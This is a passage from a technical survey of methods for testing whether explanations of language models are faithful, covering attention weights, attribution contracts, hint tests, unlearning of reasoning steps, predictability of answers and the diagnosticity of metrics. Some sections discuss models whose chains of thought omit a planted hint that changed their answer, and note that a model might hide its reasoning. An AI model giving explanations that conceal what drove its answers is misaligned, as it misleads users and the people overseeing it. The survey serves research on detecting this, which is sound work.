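Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for counterexamples has become unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves information out, and they expect every method to fail on some inputs. If so, researchers learn little new by showing that another method isn't perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to decide when a method is faithful enough to use.

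The argument is a little too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Leave-one-out scores omit nearly everything about how a model works, but they give the exact effect of deleting each word separately. A method fails when people take its scores to mean more than that. Most users do want to draw broader conclusions, so it matters how often the explanation misleads them.

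Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a post about Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper, similarly advises researchers to test whether attention is faithful in their own setting instead of taking one position for all settings. The other is by region of the input, such as groups of similar texts or even single texts. This second way matters more to someone who has to act on one decision, because a good average doesn't guarantee that the explanation of that decision is reliable.

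The diabetes records show why regions matter. Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights altered the prediction when the model identified a patient as diabetic, but usually not when it didn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries were also least successful on the diabetic cases at changing the attention without changing the predictions. A single score for the dataset would combine a group in which the weights matter with one in which they mostly don't. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to define such regions and how to set a threshold for "faithful enough". The threshold will depend on how harmful it would be to be misled.

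A counterexample can contribute to this kind of assessment if the evaluator reports enough about it:

- the exact claim it refutes, such as "the output depends on these weights"
- what stayed the same, including whether that was the label or the probability, and how closely it matched
- how much explanations vary anyway, between repeated runs of the method or between models trained from different starting values
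- whether the evaluator sampled cases at random or searched for the worst ones, and how many cases failed
- whether the model came from ordinary training or someone built it to mislead
- which models, tasks and kinds of text the result covers

"Attention is not explanation" is too broad a conclusion to draw from the 2019 experiments. A more useful conclusion would be that, in LSTM classifiers of film reviews, an evaluator can often move the attention to different words while keeping the vectors fixed and the probability within 0.01 of its original value. This is much harder in medical records where the model has identified diabetes. A developer could use these results to decide whether to show attention weights to a doctor, and for which patients.

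## Testing explanations of language models that generate text

A classifier gives one probability for each label, so an attribution method has a single number to explain. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Which words produced the output therefore depends on whether "the output" means one token or the whole answer, and on whether the model's own earlier words count as input. Language models can also generate written explanations of their answers. These self-explanations don't score the input words, so an evaluator can't test them by removing the top-ranked words.

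### Specifying what the scores explain

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that word scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things:

- the number to explain, such as a token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or its logit
- what stays fixed while the evaluator alters the rest
- the output, which could be a single token, a passage or the whole answer
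- the process by which the model generates text, for instance from left to right or by gradually filling in a masked text
- which words are eligible to receive a score

Nguyen calls this specification an attribution contract, and gives the example of the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."', which the model answers with "Le chien est noir." A user who wants to explain the word "noir" can get two different results from integrated gradients, and both can be correct. If the model's earlier words are eligible for credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help determine what is likely to come next. If the earlier words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, most of the credit goes to "black".

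The test has to follow the contract. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible words, keep the fixed parts fixed, and measure the change in the number that the contract names. Here are some invented probabilities for the translation:

| Words removed | Probability of "noir" as the next word | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "Le chien est" | 0.01 | does not apply |
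| "black" | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "dog" | 0.90 | 0.04 |

If the evaluator can remove words from both the prompt and the earlier French text, an explanation that ranks "Le", "chien" and "est" first passes the test easily. Removing those three words lowers the probability of "noir" by 0.89, because the model would then start its sentence with "Le".

If only the prompt is eligible, the evaluator must leave "Le chien est" in place. A good explanation now ranks "black" first, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.85, while removing "dog" changes nothing. Removing the French words would test the explanation on words it was not meant to score.

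An explanation of the whole answer needs a different test. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Without "dog" in the input, the model is unlikely to write "chien", so "dog" matters as much as "black". After changing the input, the evaluator has to calculate the probability of the original answer. If the model wrote a new answer instead, it might produce "Le chat est noir", and comparing the two sentences would not show how much the probability of the original had changed.

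Mixing up these contracts can mislead a developer. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains a false statement, and the scores for that statement fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. The developer might conclude that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, because the scores included the model's own words and so don't measure the effect of the document alone. To measure that, the developer would keep the summary fixed up to the false statement and score only the document. This could lead to a different repair, such as correcting a confusing passage in the document.

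Nguyen used integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B to measure how much it matters whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit. The test used 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The earlier words received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. Making the earlier words ineligible changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared an average of 56% of their top five tokens.

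Even switching from a token's probability to its logarithm lowered the rank correlation to 0.47, although the two always rise and fall together. The rankings can differ because integrated gradients averages gradients over a path. At any single point on the path, the two gradients differ only by a constant factor and would rank the words identically, but that factor changes from point to point.

These figures come from one attribution method and short answers, so they could be very different for a long report, but the need for a contract doesn't depend on them. Nguyen points out that some methods that look like competitors measure different things. ContextCite, for example, scores sources in the prompt by their effect on the whole answer, while the Inseq toolkit typically scores the prompt and the earlier output by their effect on the next token. A single ranking of the two would mainly reflect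 which contract the evaluator chose.

### When the scores don't add up

The scores from integrated gradients normally add up to the change in output, but the way a model generates text can prevent this. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the model may switch to different networks, which makes the output jump. The gradients do not include this jump.

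On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of networks fixed, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The gap also generally shrank with more steps on Steerling-8B, a model from Nguyen's employer, Guide Labs.

A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a bad ranking. On OLMoE, Nguyen found that the method's rankings beat random ones for 91% of tokens when removing the top-ranked words first, and for 78% when putting them back first. The size of the gap was only weakly related to these results. Nguyen concludes that judging the method by its sum would reject rankings that the removal test shows to be correct. This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the rankings are better than chance.

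### Two tests of stated reasons

Self-explanations need other tests, because they can include words that are not in the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues designed two such tests. They trained versions of T5-base, a small model by current standards, to give answers and explanations.

In the counterfactual test, the evaluator inserts words that change the model's answer and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral", meaning that the premise neither proves nor rules out the hypothesis. When the evaluator inserts "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model answers "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

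A second T5 model proposed the insertions, trying four positions in each text and four candidates at each position. Atanasova and colleagues also tried random adjectives and adverbs. These are the worst results on each of their three datasets, combining both kinds of insertion:

| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation omitted it | Share of all texts |
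|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it depends partly on how hard the evaluator searched. Trying more insertions would probably raise it, even if the model's explanations stayed the same. The middle column reflects the explanations more directly, but it also depends on which words the evaluator inserts. For most combinations of dataset and model, explanations omitted random words more often than words proposed by the trained editor. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words were rare in the dataset.

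They also concede that an inserted word might affect the model indirectly, by making it give more weight to something else. An explanation that named only this other influence would then be incomplete but not false. A simple word match can also miss a paraphrase, although they found none when they checked 800 cases by hand.

In the input reconstruction test, the evaluator builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, the model answers "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The evaluator turns this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model now answers that the hypothesis follows, so the stated reason doesn't support its original answer.

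This test resembles sufficiency but uses the stated reasons instead of the top-ranked words. It requires a reliable way to turn an explanation into an input, which Atanasova and colleagues had for only two of the datasets. For e-SNLI, they used common phrasings such as "X is the same as Y" and could rebuild at most 4,487 of about 10,000 inputs. They found unfaithful explanations for up to 40.3% of the ComVE inputs and 9.7% of the e-SNLI inputs. (The paper's prose gives 14% for e-SNLI, but that figure doesn't appear in its results table.) The 9.7% figure counts every input they couldn't rebuild as having a faithful explanation, so it probably understates how many are unfaithful.

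### Whether these tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that these tests only compare a model's outputs with each other and don't examine how the model produced them. A model trained to imitate both answers and explanations might produce each through a separate internal process, so its explanations could agree with its answers in every test without describing how it reached those answers. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

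They are right that passing such a test doesn't prove an explanation faithful, but how far the objection applies depends on what the explanation claims. If a model's explanation is that it answered "contradiction" because the suit is blue, an evaluator can change the colour and see whether the answer changes. Outputs are the right evidence here because the claim is about how the output depends on the input. The objection applies in full to claims about internal steps. If a model's explanation is that it worked out 3! by multiplying 1 by 2 and then by 3, its outputs can't show whether it did so or recalled the answer. If the objection applied to every claim, it would also rule out the removal tests that researchers use for attribution methods, since those compare outputs too.

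Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight versions of existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tests gave widely different results. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%. Some of the difference comes from comparing explanations written after the answer with chains of thought written before it.

GPT-2 got both perfect and failing scores on e-SNLI because it almost never changed its answer, whatever the evaluator did. It scored 0% when the evaluator cut its reasoning short, replaced it with dots or added mistakes to it, because passing those tests requires the answer to change. It scored 100% when the evaluator reworded the reasoning or suggested a wrong answer, because passing those tests requires the answer to stay the same.

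Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley averaging to score the input words twice, once for their contribution to the answer and once for their contribution to the explanation. It then compares the two sets of scores by cosine similarity. It doesn't alter the input in a special way for each test. Suppose the answer draws on "tall", "blue" and "suit" in the proportions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the proportions for the explanation are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.99. If they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.28, and the evaluator can see that the explanation neglects "blue".

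This comes closer to measuring how the model uses its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank still classify it as a measure of self-consistency. An explanation could draw on "blue" to the right degree and still misstate why the word mattered.

This comparison tested GPT-2 and the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models of 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Chat versions were generally more self-consistent than base versions, and larger models weren't clearly better than smaller ones.

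### Intervening on the model's parameters

A common way to test whether a chain of thought describes a model's internal steps is to damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that the model retains the knowledge behind a deleted sentence, so it may reconstruct the missing step and give the same answer. They say such tests measure contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written text. The researchers want to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches what is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

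Take an invented question, "Would a pear sink in water?" The model writes, "A pear is less dense than water. Things less dense than water float." It then answers "No". The test proceeds as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one sentence less probable, while keeping its other behaviour as close as possible to the original.
3. Ask the altered copy the question and have it answer directly, without writing any reasoning.
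4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence.

If a copy that has unlearned the sentence about the pear's density answers "Yes", the information in that sentence contributed to the original model's answer. Tutek and colleagues count a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. As a finer measure, they also record how much the probability of the original answer falls, which shows which sentences mattered most.

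The result is meaningful only if the training removed the right information and little else. Tutek and colleagues therefore check how much less probable the sentence became, how many answers to other questions in the same dataset stayed the same, and whether the model still does well on a general knowledge test. For Llama 3 8B on school science questions, sentences became 43.2% less probable on average, 98.3% of the answers to other questions stayed the same, and the general knowledge score went from 63.9 to 63.8.

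Across four models and four datasets, unlearning often changed the model's answer. The reasoning that the altered models then wrote tended to support different answers too, which suggests that unlearning affected more than a preference for one option. People didn't find the sentences that the test identified as important especially plausible as reasons.

If the answer does not change, the training may have missed the relevant information, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the interventions that changed the answers were valid.

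Accidental changes to answers raise the share of chains that pass. If each round of unlearning altered 1.7% of answers by accident, as the figure for Llama 3 8B allows, about 8% of five-sentence chains would pass for that reason alone. An evaluator could measure the rate of accidental changes by unlearning unrelated sentences and counting how often the answer changes.

The direct answer in step 3 also limits what the test can show. Tutek and colleagues leave out the written reasoning so that the model can't take its answer from that text. But the user saw an answer that the model gave after writing its reasoning, and it may have reached that answer differently. The test shows that the model's parameters contain something like the stated reasoning and that this affects the direct answer, but not that the model followed those steps when it wrote them.

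### When an explanation leaves something out

Many reports of unfaithful chains of thought come from hint tests. The evaluator adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and looks for cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the evaluator counts it as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this with three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a label hidden in the formatting, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint. (A language model decided whether each explanation mentioned it, and agreed with people's judgements 80% of the time.)

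They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. Replacing the whole chain of reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60%. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the unlearning test could assess had at least one faithful step. Gemma did comparatively well on the test with dots but comparatively badly on unlearning.

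Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a network's calculation. Using causal analysis, they also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer even when it never mentions the hint.

The distinction is sound, but the tests don't contradict each other. A chain of thought can include steps that affected the answer and still omit the professor's suggestion. That omission is serious for a user who wants to know whether the model was just agreeing with an authority, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate. An evaluator can report that the explanation omitted a hint that changed the answer, instead of labelling the whole explanation.

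Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, that chance was nearly 90% with 16 explanations. They take this as evidence of incompleteness, since the model can mention the hint if it has enough attempts.

But generating 16 explanations can make rare mentions of the hint look common. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its explanations for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention it would be 89%. A user normally sees one explanation, so the rate for a single attempt matters more. For the hidden label and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

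Hint tests also become harder to run as models improve, because stronger models switch to a planted answer less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues called this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and proposed a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model outputs a diagnosis of heart disease and an explanation that the patient's age was decisive. An observer who believes the explanation should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

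Researchers tested 18 models from five families released in 2025: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no or either-or questions and explained its answers. Six datasets described people or patients, with questions such as whether an employee would leave or a cancer would return. A seventh, Moral Machines, posed dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. In the first six, both cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.

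Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Each saw a case, the tested model's answer and the similar case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the similar case. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

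For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, a normalised gain of 34.7%. A gain of zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain that they made the predictions worse. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
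| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain. More reasoning before answering made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the much longer chains of thought.

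The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas was −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

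Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. For the models they list, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading. Some of those predictions may have been wrong without the explanation too, so these percentages don't measure how often explanations caused the errors.

Some wrong predictions were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

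### Explanations written by other models

A helpful explanation might not contain any information from inside the model. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected a small edit to the case to change the model's answer. One of them, Qwen3-32B, made this mistake 38.8% of the time when the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced the rate to 20.4%. Any sensible account of the first answer might have reduced this error.

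To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family. These are the average normalised gains:

| Family | With its own explanations | With other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
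| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) Predictors anticipated every family's answers more accurately from its own explanations than from substitutes, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how briefly the employee had worked there, while Claude's stressed other factors, such as low pay and an entry-level job. Five predictors then had to anticipate GPT-5.2's answer for a similar employee who had worked there longer and was better educated. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong when given Claude's.

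Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. The difference is consistent but small. Other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't require self-knowledge. The shared part of the explanations can still be true. If two models both rely on a patient's chest pain, either one's explanation could accurately describe the other.

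### Whether predictability is faithfulness or usefulness

The best argument for calling this a test of faithfulness is that it scores predictions against the model's own behaviour rather than human annotations or correct diagnoses, so an accurate explanation of a bad decision can score well. The test also covers cases the model hadn't seen when it wrote the explanation. If faithfulness means correctly describing how the output depends on the input, an explanation that predicts new outputs is partly faithful. The advantage over other models' explanations supports this argument, because those explained the same answer and were often at least as well written.

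The best argument for calling it usefulness rather than faithfulness is that the result depends on the reader. The same kind of explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when Qwen3-32B was the predictor and by 4.8 points when Gemini 3 Flash was, and Gemini was already more accurate than Qwen without them. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so it shouldn't change when someone else reads the explanation. An explanation could also help without being true, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map. For example, if a model described its easy cases in confident language, a predictor could learn to expect the same answer again.

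The second argument is stronger for the headline gain, which measures how useful explanations are for one task, predicting what the model will do. The comparison with other models' explanations comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it controls for much of the benefit that any plausible explanation would provide.

How well explanations help predict a model's behaviour may be unrelated to how useful they are for other tasks. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt and measured whether models then answered more questions correctly. Explanations from an external language model typically helped most on classification tasks, whereas self-explanations had done best at predicting a model's behaviour. Choosing the self-explanations that scored highest for faithfulness improved results only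 slightly on average, and sometimes made them worse. Which explanations scored highest also differed substantially between faithfulness metrics.

Mayne and colleagues' evidence covers only short choices between two options, and they consider extending the measure to free text an open problem. They also caution that a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning might behave differently from the ones they tested.

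An evaluator could make the method a closer test of faithfulness by choosing the similar cases according to what each explanation claims. If GPT-5.2's explanation is that an employee's short service was decisive, the evaluator could change only the length of service in one case and only a supposedly irrelevant feature in another. Mayne and colleagues avoid relying on single changes because models may combine features in ways that such changes can't reveal, so the evaluator would also need cases where both features change.

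## Checking the metric and reporting the result

Faithfulness metrics, like explanations, can be wrong. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used four attribution methods to explain why a classifier rated the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. The sufficiency metric ranked leave-one-out's explanation first and LIME's last. Another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the classifier's decision changes, ranked LIME's first and leave-one-out's last. An evaluator who used only one of these metrics would have had no reason to doubt its ranking.

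### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues test metrics on pairs of explanations for the same output. Write u for the more faithful explanation in a pair and v for the less faithful one. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F puts them in the right order:

D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, the evaluator collects many pairs and counts how often the metric gets the order right. Here is an invented count with five texts:

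| Text | Comprehensiveness of u and v | Does removing the top word change the decision, for u and v? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62, 0.10 | yes, no |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.31 | no, no |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.08 | no, no |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.12 | no, no |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.05 | no, no |

Comprehensiveness is right on four of the five texts, so its diagnosticity is 0.8. The top-word metric is right on the first text and ties on the other four. The formula counts ties as failures, so the metric's diagnosticity is 0.2.

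Nobody has pairs of real explanations for which it is certain which one is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues use pairs in which one explanation, u, is very likely more faithful than the other, v. They take u from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients, and create v by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1. They prove that if u is more faithful than v with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity. They argue that ε is small because the methods used for u rely on the model and the random scores don't, but they can't measure ε.

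They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a CNN (a simpler network that processes short sequences of words). The table gives averages over the datasets. The last column shows the number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
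| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation between scores and confidence as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation with single-word drops | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on average and needed only one run for each of their five cut-offs. The two correlation metrics need one run per word, which came to 193 for the average IMDB review. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

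The top-word metric scored only 8.1%, mainly because removing one word rarely changes a decision and so produces many ties. The low score doesn't mean that the metric preferred random scores the rest of the time. Evaluators should report ties separately, because a metric that can't distinguish two explanations has a different fault from one that ranks them in the wrong order.

Diagnosticity also depends on the exact version of a metric. Monotonicity did well here, but random scores ranked first on Zhou and Shah's version, which uses the number of words put back instead of the size of each word's score.

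### What beating a random explanation proves

If a metric regularly scores LIME above random numbers, it can distinguish an explanation with some information about the model from one with none. This is worth checking because random scores came second under the soft sufficiency test that Huang and Chan corrected. But evaluators usually want to compare two informative methods, and LIME and SHAP probably differ much less from each other than LIME does from noise. Comprehensiveness failed on about a quarter of the pairs even when one explanation was noise. Averaging over hundreds of texts reduces such errors, so the metric may still rank methods correctly on average, but its score for a single explanation is much less reliable.

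The pairs may also make removal metrics look better than they are. LIME and leave-one-out score words by removing them, and metrics give higher scores to methods that share their definition of importance.

Beating random scores also doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model. Suppose a program looks up each word in a sentiment dictionary and gives "superb" and "dull" high scores without running the classifier. It would beat random scores on most film reviews, because most sentiment classifiers rely on such words. Sarpong and Commey list a check that would expose this program, in which the evaluator replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and sees whether the explanations change. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. They consider the check necessary but not sufficient. An evaluator could also use the dictionary program as a control,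 much as Mayne and colleagues used explanations written by other models.

### Changing the model to create known pairs

Random scores are a reasonable control for word scores. For self-explanations, random text is a poor control because a metric could rate it poorly just for being gibberish. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead use two readable explanations and alter the model so that only one fits it.

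Zaman and Srivastava test a metric by giving two copies of a model different false facts. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they give one copy the false fact that Berlin is the capital and the other the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They then use the metric to score this explanation and the matching one about London on the first copy. The metric is right if it scores the Berlin explanation higher.

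The main experiments put the false fact in the prompt and used explanations written to match it. The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting, and multi-step reasoning questions. One counting question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The normal answer is two, and it is still two for a copy of the model that has been told that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture.

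The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. A metric with finely graded scores would get about 0.50 by chance.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP on the reasoning | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
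| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Inserting words (the counterfactual test) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beats chance, a score of 0.50, for every model and task. Rewording scored above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions. The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots was right 82% of the time for Qwen on fact-checking but 28% for Gemma, so an evaluator can't assume that a metric validated on one model will work on another. Using larger Qwen models, up to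 72 billion parameters, didn't consistently improve the results.

The scores near zero in the last two rows come from metrics with pass-or-fail results, which produce many ties. A metric that passed or failed each explanation at random would score only 0.25, so 0.50 is too high a standard for them. Grading the result helps. On fact-checking, the metric with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.008 when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, and 0.824 when it measured the change in the answer's score.

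The method depends on the model having adopted the false fact. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how probable the two explanations were under the altered model, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the new facts conflicted with very well-known ones. The most impressive result in the table, 0.94 for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogies, so it isn't good evidence that CC-SHAP works.

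Putting the false fact in the prompt also means that the faithful explanation repeats the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so a metric could succeed by detecting the repetition. Zaman and Srivastava also tried writing the false facts into Qwen's parameters, which avoids this. Average diagnosticity was lower with this approach, but the metrics' scores under the two approaches were strongly correlated.

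### The ICE framework

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the random control into every measurement. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, and it tests one explanation as follows:

1. Take the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Keep these tokens, and delete or replace the rest.
3. Calculate how much of the model's original confidence remains.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens from the same text, each as large as the highlighted set.
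5. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

Step 3 uses the model's score s for its answer and adjusts for the score it gives to an empty text:

retention = (s(altered text) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The formula ranks sets of words in the wrong order if the empty text scores higher than the full one, because the denominator is then negative and a set with a higher score gets a lower retention.

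ICE uses two removal operators for models that generate text. The first deletes the other words. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. Infill keeps the text at its original length but produces strings such as "gorgeous a seductive an". In the example, the score after infill is 0.61 and retention falls to 0.39. The win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

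The statistical test asks how often a random set would do as well as the explanation:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 sets has a p-value of 5/51, or 0.098. Basu and Chakraborty call this result strong faithfulness, but it would not be significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05. The smallest possible p-value with 50 sets is 1/51, about 0.02.

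This minimum is a problem when an evaluator tests many texts and corrects for false positives. Basu and Chakraborty's correction sorts the p-values and requires the i-th smallest of n to be at most 0.10 × i/n. With 500 texts and 50 random sets, no explanation can count as significant unless at least 99 do. Their tests on BERT used 100 random sets, which lowers that number to 50, or 10% of the texts. The share of significant explanations was 0% in 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, and 11.4% or more in the other three. Some of those zeros may be due only to having too few random sets.

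### How often the operator changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven models, from GPT-2 to models with 8 billion parameters. They used four English datasets, and reviews or other opinion texts in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. They call an average win rate above 60% "faithful", 55% to 60% "weakly faithful", 50% to 55% "near random", and below 50% "anti-faithful".

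For attention weights on the English datasets, switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of 28 cases:

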